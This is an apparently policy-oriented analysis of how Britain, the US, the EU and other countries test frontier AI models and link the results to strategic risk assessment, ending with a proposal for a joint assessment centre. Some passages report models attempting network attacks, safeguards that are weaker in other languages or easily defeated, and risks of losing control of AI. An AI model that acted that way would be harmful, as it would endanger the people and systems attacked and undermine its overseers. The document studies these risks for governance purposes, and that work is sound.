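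In principle, this could connect tests with strategy better than anything in Britain. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and he can ask the White House officials who supervise the testers for the test results. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that his Force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

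But Trump gave the Force the task of keeping America ahead in AI, and its report must also cover the harm excessive regulation could do. Analysts whose chairman is responsible for keeping America ahead may hesitate to write that the leading American companies are the main source of danger. The Force also has only one deadline, and its February 2027 report will need replacing within months.

It will also follow up on the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to keep an internal team that checks those controls, and to accept outside auditors (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). Clayton said the Force had set out a protocol to make sure this happens. By November, the government had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

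### The European Union has the law

The European Union started from legislation. Its AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces them. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. A common rule of thumb for the language models behind chatbots is:

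training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would exceed the threshold. Because the threshold measures training computation rather than danger, a smaller model trained on a larger one's answers could be dangerous and still fall below it. The Commission can therefore also designate models individually.

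A developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If the developer's documents leave doubts, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access, including to the source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

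No British or American tester has powers like these. But the Act doesn't make developers wait for official approval before release, and developers normally do the testing themselves. The AI Office uses its own tests to investigate doubts. A European official with the right to examine a model may therefore see less of it before release than a British tester whom the developer has invited in.

The scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then investigate the model. Companies often hold the evidence the panel needs, so the panel can ask the Commission to request information from them. In Britain, an outside scientist with the same suspicion could write to the institute or a newspaper, but would have no formal way to start an inquiry.

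The link with strategic assessment is much weaker. Member states remain responsible for national security, and the Act excludes military and national security uses of AI. The Union has an intelligence centre in its diplomatic service, but it depends on what national agencies choose to share. French intelligence could learn that a criminal group was adapting an open model and never tell the AI Office.

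### Five smaller designs

South Korea placed its institute in a public electronics research laboratory and then gave it a legal basis in the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The act also requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks and report the results to the science ministry. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times the European one, so the act covers fewer models.

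Singapore's institute is part of Nanyang Technological University, which makes it easier to hire researchers and publish with them. The government looks for unfamiliar future dangers separately, and began doing so long before Singapore had anyone to test AI models. It has run a horizon-scanning programme for national security since 2004, and has a strategic futures centre in the Prime Minister's Office.

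Japan's institute brings together many ministries and agencies, with a small secretariat in a public technology agency. Much of its output is guidance on how companies should test their own systems. Canada divides its research money between projects the government directs and projects independent scientists propose, which gives some protection against officials looking only for the dangers they already know. Australia's institute, part of the industry department, advises existing regulators on AI and has no enforcement powers.

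None of these countries has a company at the front of the field, so their testers can study models already on sale, or open models, more easily than unreleased American ones.

### Testing across borders

Ten members, including the European Commission, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Its members run joint tests, partly to check whether laboratories that follow the same method get the same results.

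In one exercise, network members tested two open models in ten languages, including French and Telugu. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, which a purely British or American test could have missed. The next exercise examined AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. According to the AI Security Institute, the network met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue its work on best practice in evaluation and open questions in measurement.

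Shared methods help institutes avoid duplicating work. If Korean testers trust the result of a British cyber test, they can spend their time testing how a model handles Korean.

The British and American institutes work together more closely than the network as a whole does. NIST lists a joint pre-deployment test from when both still had "safety" in their names. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, although neither government had a publicly known testing agreement with the company. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July, which would let anyone download the model and run it without the company's supervision. The institutes published their first findings on 23 July.

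ExploitBench, one of the two main tests described in CAISI (2026), consists of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open model, GLM-5.2. But it never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading models did on about 20 of the 41. No successes in 41 attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent.

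The other test was "The Last Ones", the British range with 32 steps:

| Model | Average step reached | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable American models | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. But it finished the range only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first to do so. Its average is also close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, about five months before Kimi K3. That gap fits the institute's estimate that open models trail by four to seven months.

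The most worrying result is that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Ordinary customers get the leading American models with safeguards on, but anyone who uses Kimi K3 gets roughly the same model the testers used. Moonshot later released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported, so it can no longer withdraw the model.

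The assessment was preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their cyber tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They published nothing on biology. The American framework doesn't cover this gap either, since it would examine only the best American models, according to a Politico report relayed by Semafor.

### The International AI Safety Report

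The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit in 2023, is the closest thing to a shared strategic assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, chairs it. More than 100 independent experts contribute, and a panel nominated by about 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations advises them. The British institute provides the secretariat, but Bengio and the writers decide its content.

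The International AI Safety Report has appeared in full twice, in January 2025 and February 2026. It reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the available safeguards work. The risks it covers include deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; failures of the systems themselves, including loss of control; and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. It therefore covers much more than the British directors' letter of November 2026, which dealt mainly with the automation of AI research. The second edition concluded that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present pace or speed up dramatically.

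The report's three futures fairly summarise a divided field, but a minister can't budget for all three at once. The report gives no overall probability for each, recommends no policies, and uses only open evidence. Governments still have to add secret intelligence about hostile states, judge how vulnerable their own hospitals and power stations are, and decide how much risk to accept.

The report's advantage over any national assessment is that experts from rival countries can agree on the evidence without their governments agreeing on what to do. China nominated a member of the first edition's panel, although it does not belong to the testing network. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, which makes the report easier for American officials to ignore.

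It also goes out of date quickly. The second edition came out two months before Mythos and five months before AI agents attacked real organisations during tests. Two short updates in the autumn of 2025 had been an attempt to deal with this problem. A minister reading a full edition that is almost a year old should ask the country's own testers what has changed.

### Powers, independence and access

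| | Who tests before release | Authority | Who assesses strategic risk | How the two are linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | Intelligence analysts, MI5's AI centre, Government Office for Science | The institute's experts contribute to MI5's centre and to scenarios |
| United States | CAISSI; an NSA-led process for cyber | Voluntary agreements, with export controls in the background | National Intelligence Council; Super Intelligence Force | White House offices supervise the testers and belong to the same policy process |
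| European Union | Mainly developers; the AI Office can test | AI Act | Mainly member states | The scientific panel can alert the Commission to a dangerous model |

Legal power over AI models and early access to them have not gone together. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but it does not appear to have published anything like the British institute's series of tests on unreleased models. The British institute has no such power, yet it has had early access to most of the important models, apparently because developers value its findings. Skilled testers seem to matter more than legal powers while companies cooperate. If a company refuses, only the Commission can compel it, and it can do little about a model that a foreign developer keeps out of Europe.

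Testers' independence depends more on their habits, such as publishing results, than on where they sit in government. Both the British and the American testers moved closer to the centre of government in 2026, the British to the Cabinet Office in July and the Americans towards the White House in the autumn. The British institute kept publishing, including an embarrassing account of attacks by its own agents, while the American centre went quiet. A legal duty to publish at least a summary of each evaluation would protect the testers' independence in both countries at very little cost.

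Access depends mainly on where the developers are. American officials can ask to see a new American model first, while other governments must wait for the company to invite them or for the US government to consent. Open models are the exception, because anyone can download them. Singapore or Canada can test Kimi K3 as thoroughly as Britain can, so a country without privileged access can still learn much about the capabilities attackers will soon have.

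## Who brings the two kinds of assessment together in the UK, and should it be done differently?

In July 2026 the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which already housed the Joint Intelligence Committee and the officials who run the National Risk Register. Britain's testers now work in the same department as many of the people who judge longer-term risks. But ministers have not said publicly who should combine test results with intelligence, scenarios and the register, and report the overall conclusion to the Prime Minister.

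### What Burnham set up

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology almost at once. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, while telecoms, online safety and the government's digital service went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, public-sector use of AI, and the institute.

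Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. Its new AI Taskforce directs and carries out the government's AI strategy. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. The taskforce's officials report to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and to Antonia Romeo, the Cabinet Secretary. Ollie Ilott, a director general, leads the officials, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

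The taskforce's remit is to transform public services and increase growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The remit does not mention assessing risks, and Tech.eu's *UK government AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance launches* (2026) noted that the government gave few other details. Ministers want the taskforce to learn from the Vaccines Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, which had one urgent goal and whose success everyone could see. The AI Taskforce, by contrast, has to spread AI through the public sector, and its officials may come to see warnings about AI as an obstacle.

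Narayan is the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet, The Straits Times reported. His post spans the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to Raconteur. Lynch and Corbett reported that Burnham told MPs in November he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister a Cabinet seat and was now extremely relieved that he had done so.

The Prime Minister's adviser on AI cannot make decisions but has direct access to him. Jade Leung held the post until the end of September, and on 22 October Burnham was still looking for a replacement, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report. The new adviser would cover frontier AI, its use in public services, and its effect on jobs, especially those of new graduates. One person would therefore have to follow both a possible loss of control over AI and changes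 in the job market.

On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, according to the Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees*. The Institute for Government says a prime minister chooses their members and remit and can abolish them at will. The Prime Minister's Office said only that the new committee would "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely".

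Burnham already chairs the National Security Council, whose members include the foreign, home and defence secretaries. A paper on terrorists and AI could go to either group, and each could assume the other was dealing with it.

| | What it does or decides | What the government has not made public |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI | Takes decisions that bind all departments | Its members, its terms of reference, and how it will work with the National Security Council |
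| AI Taskforce | Directs AI strategy and spreads AI through the public sector | Whether it assesses risks itself or relies on other people's assessments |
| AI minister | Leads the taskforce and speaks on AI in Cabinet | How he divides his duties between two departments |
| Prime Minister's adviser | Gives advice | Who will replace Leung |
| AI Security Institute | Tests models and reports what it finds | Who in government has to respond to its findings |

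Some of these gaps are probably temporary, since the committee is new. The gap in the taskforce's remit has been there since July.

### The objections, and the government's reply

Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government think tank, calls the reorganisation a mistake. She argues that the old department could consider AI "in the round", alongside other new technologies and the government's own digital services. Narayan now works across two departments, neither of which runs the digital service, which includes the government's in-house AI developers. Dunlop also doubts that moving AI to the centre of government will by itself speed up its use, because the digital service struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office.

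Matt Clifford, who had advised Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer on AI, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, both objected to the decision before Burnham confirmed it. Clifford said a reorganisation would tie up the most senior science and technology officials at a critical moment. Hogarth said changes like this "basically distract departments for a year", and that the science department was visibly getting things done, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). Raconteur reported that he also warned that random reorganisations drive civil servants away. That would be especially damaging for the institute, whose staff could earn far more at an AI company.

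Some evidence supports their worry about lost time. The Institute for Government found in 2019 that such changes tend to reduce the productivity of a fifth of the staff by a fifth for ten months, according to Dunton, a civil service journalist. A fifth of a fifth is 4 per cent, so over ten months a department would lose about 3.3 per cent of a year's work. That average loss is small, but ten months is a long time in AI, and the average doesn't reflect Clifford's point that the senior people who should be thinking about AI also have to negotiate the new structure.

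In the House of Lords, Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government should not treat science and technology as "an isolated issue", and that the new structure would be more coherent and agile. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued that combining research with business and trade would help Britain profit from its inventions (City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*). Greg Clark, a former business secretary and former chair of the Commons science committee, agreed that the change could break down barriers between officials, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Burnham’s First Cabinet*.

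These arguments are mostly about growth. When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked what the changes would mean for the institute, the minister called them "a bold restructuring" that elevated AI to the centre, according to Computer Weekly. The minister explained why the institute was moving, but not how it would work after the move.

For risk assessment, the government has a better argument for the new arrangement than the ones ministers gave. Officials with access to test results, secret intelligence and the risk register now share a department and a senior civil servant, so one person can order them to work together. Under the old arrangement, the science department would have had to negotiate with the Cabinet Office.

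City AM, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that the idea for the change came from inside the Cabinet Office, which gained responsibility for AI policy as a result. Neither Downing Street nor the science department would comment. If the report is true, that is a reason to scrutinise the decision, but the change could still be right.

The institute's public work shows little sign of Hogarth's lost year. Between August and early December it tested two new OpenAI models, published an account of its own agents' attacks, and briefed the Prime Minister. The damage may be in less visible places, such as the Central AI Risk Function, which used to keep the AI risk register. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, warned that departments taking over the science department's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention, according to Civil Service World's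 *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026). The Cabinet Office freed some capacity by giving up responsibility for equality, digital identity and public sector fraud, but a small team could still be neglected if no minister takes an interest in it.

Dunlop accepts that the decision will stand and wants Burnham to demand clearer responsibilities. Dwayne Stewart of the research company GlobalData told Verdict that the government needed to assign responsibilities clearly for the use of AI in public services, and his advice applies equally well to assessing AI's risks.

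### Jade Leung's two jobs

Leung has worked on both sides of this divide since August 2025, when the government made her the Prime Minister's AI adviser while she was also the institute's chief technology officer. She split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). A year later she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) adds that she would also take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution at Stanford University.

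The strongest reason for a double role like this is that test results are easy to misread. Someone who helped to build the testing programme can tell the taskforce right away, without waiting for a formal paper, that ten attempts are too few to rank two models or that a company's safeguards were off during a test. Leung also gives the taskforce, whose remit is growth, at least one adviser who specialises in security. Another reason is that few people in Britain know both the technology and how ministers make decisions.

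But Leung's two roles could conflict if the taskforce wanted hospitals to adopt an AI system and the institute found a serious fault in the model behind it. She would be advising the taskforce about a warning from the institute, which she helps to lead. She might defend the institute's finding too firmly, or play it down to keep the taskforce's trust. Even if she did neither, Burnham could hear the same concern from the institute and from Leung, as the taskforce's security adviser, and wrongly think that two experts had identified it independently.

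The conflict is smaller now that she is a vice-chair, because she is further from the tests. As chief technology officer, she explained to the Prime Minister the results of technical work she was responsible for. But the Hoover fellowship gives her an outside employer, and the Cabinet Office did not say how she would handle any conflict with it. The simplest protection would be for an analyst outside the institute to comment separately on its most important findings before they reach the Prime Minister.

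Other people also connect the two sides. Ilott was a founding director of the institute and was responsible in the science department for both the institute and the economic opportunities of AI, according to his profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director in March 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ (*Interim Director*). Vallance was chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023, and the scientists who write the government's AI scenarios work for whoever holds that post.

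These personal connections probably do more to link testing with strategy than any formal procedure. They are quick and cost nothing, but they disappear when people leave. Downing Street had no adviser on AI for at least three weeks after Leung stepped back. Politico's Andrew McDonald called Narayan the government's "highest-profile (only?) AI-understander", according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. If Narayan is the only one, a reshuffle could remove much of the Cabinet's knowledge of AI.

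### Could a model help a small group make a biological weapon?

Suppose a company gives the institute a new model before release, and Burnham asks whether it could help a small group of terrorists make a biological weapon. The institute can measure how much the model improves beginners' laboratory work and how long the institute's specialists need to defeat the safeguards. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) confirms that the institute covered both subjects in its first two years of testing. The institute does not publish what result would lead it to raise the alarm.

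Its experts contribute to MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre. The centre can add information that laboratory tests can't provide, such as how many groups want such a weapon and whether any has the money, equipment and training. The centre has probably written about this form of misuse, since it is the one that most concerns MI5's director general, but no such paper is public.

A simplified calculation shows why Burnham needs both contributions. All the figures here are invented. Imagine that five groups will try within two years, and that each has to get through four stages: learning what to do, obtaining materials, making the agent and delivering it. With a 20 per cent chance at each stage, a group's overall chance of success is:

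0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16 per cent

The chance that at least one of the five succeeds is then about 0.8 per cent. If the model doubles the chance of success at two of the stages, each group's overall chance rises fourfold to 0.64 per cent, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 3.2 per cent.

The institute could help estimate the doubling, and its tests of safeguards could help estimate how many groups would get the model's help. If safeguards kept that help from four of the five groups, the chance would fall to about 1.3 per cent. MI5 would have to estimate how many groups there are. If there were ten instead of five, and all of them got the model's help, the chance would be about 6.2 per cent. An error in the intelligence could therefore matter as much as an error in the tests.

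The calculation also assumes that the groups and stages are independent, but a group with one skilled biologist may do better at several stages, and one successful jailbreak posted online could help every group. Specialists in health and defence would also have to judge whether the 20 per cent figure reflects how hard the materials are to obtain.

The National Risk Register scores the likelihood of malicious risks over two years out of 5. A chance of 0.8 per cent scores 2, 3.2 per cent scores 3, and 6.2 per cent scores 4. When the responsible department updates its entry, it probably uses the threat centre's work to show how AI affects the risk, at least in the classified version, but the government has not described that step. The model may have been on sale for months by the time the updated entry appears.

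The Cabinet committee could then, for example, tell departments to tighten controls on laboratory supplies, pay for better detection of disease, or draft a law. Its decisions bind British departments but not an American AI company, so ministers would have to persuade the developer to delay the model. Burnham could instead take the question to the National Security Council.

| Step | Documented | Inferred |
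|---|---|---|
| The institute tests the model | It tests help with biology and the strength of safeguards | What result would count as alarming |
| MI5's centre adds intelligence | The institute's experts contribute to the centre | That the centre has assessed this question and sees new results before a model's release |
| The responsible department updates the risk register | It must consider how AI affects its risks | That it receives the centre's paper and changes the score because of it |
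| Ministers decide | Cabinet committees can bind all departments | That this question would go to the AI committee |

Information should also flow from the intelligence agencies to the institute. If MI5 learned that a group was using a model to translate laboratory manuals and solve practical problems, the institute could test how well the model does those tasks. The public can't see how often specific intelligence leads to a new test.

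This question at least has a plausible route through government, because there is a possible attacker for MI5 to investigate. In September Evan Hubinger, an expert at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. An official would first have to ask whether he meant that AI would cause extinction or only pose a risk of it. If he meant extinction, and the danger were the same every year, the chance would be just over 5 per cent in five years. On the register's scale, that would score 4 for likelihood and the maximum for impact.

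Nobody in government has a clear duty to check such a claim. The institute can look for warning signs in today's models, but busy ministers on a committee would have to judge the rest themselves.

### Four places to put strategic assessment

The government could give the whole job to the AI Security Institute. The institute says its purpose is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and calls itself the world's largest government team researching AI safety and security. Ministers already point to it when MPs and peers ask about long-term risk, and its directors went some way towards strategic assessment in their November letter.

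A separate unit at the centre of government would instead collect the institute's findings along with everyone else's. The old science department tried something similar with the Central AI Risk Function. Dunlop's case for considering AI as a whole supports the idea, though she does not call for such a unit.

In a joint centre, testers, intelligence analysts and other specialists would sit together and agree on an assessment. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, chose this design for threats from people who use AI, and MI5 runs the centre. The TRAINS Taskforce in the US has a similar design, but the American testing institute chaired it. MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce* reports that the taskforce's members were to attack models to find weaknesses and also carry out joint national security risk assessments.

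The last possibility is a body independent of ministers. The House of Lords committee that examined extreme risks in 2021 came closest to proposing one when it suggested a chief risk officer who could challenge departments. Britain already has an independent economic forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility. It has produced the government's official economic forecasts since 2010 and has a legal right to the government information it needs.

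### Access and independence

The institute has much better access than a central unit would, because its agreements with developers cover unreleased models and its staff know which questions to ask. A central unit could read the institute's findings, but it might not see the raw test records or learn what a company's engineers said in private. The government has not published terms that set out how much of this material the institute can share.

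A joint centre could solve this problem by including people from the institute, who would examine the raw material and share their conclusions. Companies might prefer to deal with an intelligence service, which is used to protecting secrets, but they might also become more guarded if they thought everything they disclosed would reach MI5. The American arrangement partly avoided this difficulty because developers dealt with a standards agency that brought in the security specialists itself.

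An independent body would have the weakest access unless Parliament gave it legal powers. The Office for Budget Responsibility has a right to information that the government holds, but most of the important evidence about frontier models belongs to private companies, many of them American. The independent body's staff would also need security clearance and a way to use intelligence without revealing its source.

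The ranking is almost reversed for independence. An independent body could publish a judgement that embarrassed the Prime Minister. A central unit reporting to the AI Taskforce would work for people whose success depends on the spread of AI. Analysts at the institute would depend on developers for access and on ministers for money, and would share its directors' interest in more testing.

In a joint centre, people with different interests can check one another. If the institute exaggerated a model's abilities, MI5 could point out that no known group was able to use them. But the members could also trade concessions until everyone accepted the wording, and a minister might learn very little from the result.

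A body independent of ministers could still make wrong judgements, because it would probably recruit from the same small group of experts as the institute and rely on the same figures from developers. It would do better to hire some economists, engineers and former intelligence analysts who have never worked in AI safety and might question assumptions that everyone in the field shares.

### Speed, overlap and urgent work

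A strategic assessment need not appear within six days, as the institute's findings on Mythos Preview did, but it can't wait a year, because an annual assessment could easily miss the point when AI starts improving itself. The directors warned in their November letter that signs of this might become available only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

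If an independent body reported every six months, and the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, models could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long by the next report. If it reported every three months, the tasks could be about 1.6 times as long. The institute or a joint centre could manage quarterly updates more easily than an independent body, since their staff would already be following the tests.

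A new central unit or independent body would also overlap with the institute, MI5's centre, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Office for Science, which all assess some part of the problem. Asking OpenAI and Anthropic for the same data again would waste time and might make the companies less willing to help. It would be much more useful for a second team to separately assess the data the government already has, because the two teams can catch each other's mistakes.

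The greatest danger to strategic assessment inside the institute is that urgent work will displace it. By April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models in about two and a half years, or roughly one a month. If its strategic analysts spent two weeks helping to test each new model, they would lose about half their year. A manager would find it hard to refuse that help, because a company would be waiting for the test result, while nobody could judge a forecast for 2030 until then.

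Under the other designs, competing work could also distract from strategic assessment. MI5 has to stop terrorist plots now, and the AI Taskforce has to improve public services. The November Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. These are worthwhile, but the government's short description of the money did not mention strategic assessment.

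Burnham's interest in AI has followed events. The Financial Times wrote that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July, but by early December he had promised to take personal charge of Britain's defence against its risks. According to The Week, Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it had taken the attack on the pensions department and the institute's letter to get him "truly exercised". A committee that depends on the Prime Minister's interest could quickly lose its purpose if that interest fades.

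An independent body would be the least likely to be diverted by urgent work, because it would not have to test models or stop plots. Fixed publication dates would give the other designs some of the same protection.

| | Inside the institute | Central unit | Joint centre | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to developers' data | Best | Through the institute | Good, if the institute's staff belong to it | Weak without new legal powers |
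| Independence | Relies on developers and ministers | Weak if it reports to the AI Taskforce | Members can check one another | Strongest |
| Speed | Fast | Moderate | Fast on facts, slower on agreed judgements | Slow |
| Duplication | Low for tests, high for intelligence | High | Low, if it replaces separate papers | High, but gives a useful second opinion |
| Protection from urgent work | Weak | Moderate | Weak if MI5 runs it | Strongest |

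### A joint centre with a wider remit

A joint centre is the best option overall, because answering the question about biological weapons requires both test results and intelligence, and a joint centre can get both without a new law. MI5's existing centre is too narrow for the whole job. It can assess terrorists and hostile states, but a security service is an odd place to study job losses, a crash in AI investment or a company's loss of control over its own models.

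The Joint Intelligence Organisation would be a better host because it already combines secret and open evidence and belongs to the same department as the institute. A small team there could borrow staff from the institute, MI5's centre, the Government Office for Science and the Treasury for a year or two at a time. The team would need its own budget and an assessment due every three months, so that managers could not keep moving its staff to the latest emergency.

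This choice faces two serious objections. First, the organisation is used to secrecy, so MPs may never see its paper and would be unable to question it. Second, it writes largely in answer to ministers' questions, so it might neglect dangers that no minister has asked about. The team could largely solve the first problem by publishing a version without the secret evidence, with a probability and a date for each main judgement. For the second, it could choose some of its own questions, and someone outside government could publish a list of what it had missed.

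That outsider could also provide some of the independence the joint centre lacks. A reviewer with security clearance and a handful of staff could read the classified papers each year, score the forecasts that had come due, and tell MPs whether ministers had ignored an important warning, so Parliament would not need to create a large new organisation. The reviewer would not need direct access to developers, which is the hardest thing for an independent body to get.

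If the companies refused to let their information leave the institute, even in summary, the strategic analysts would have to work there instead. The government could ask the companies about this before moving anyone.
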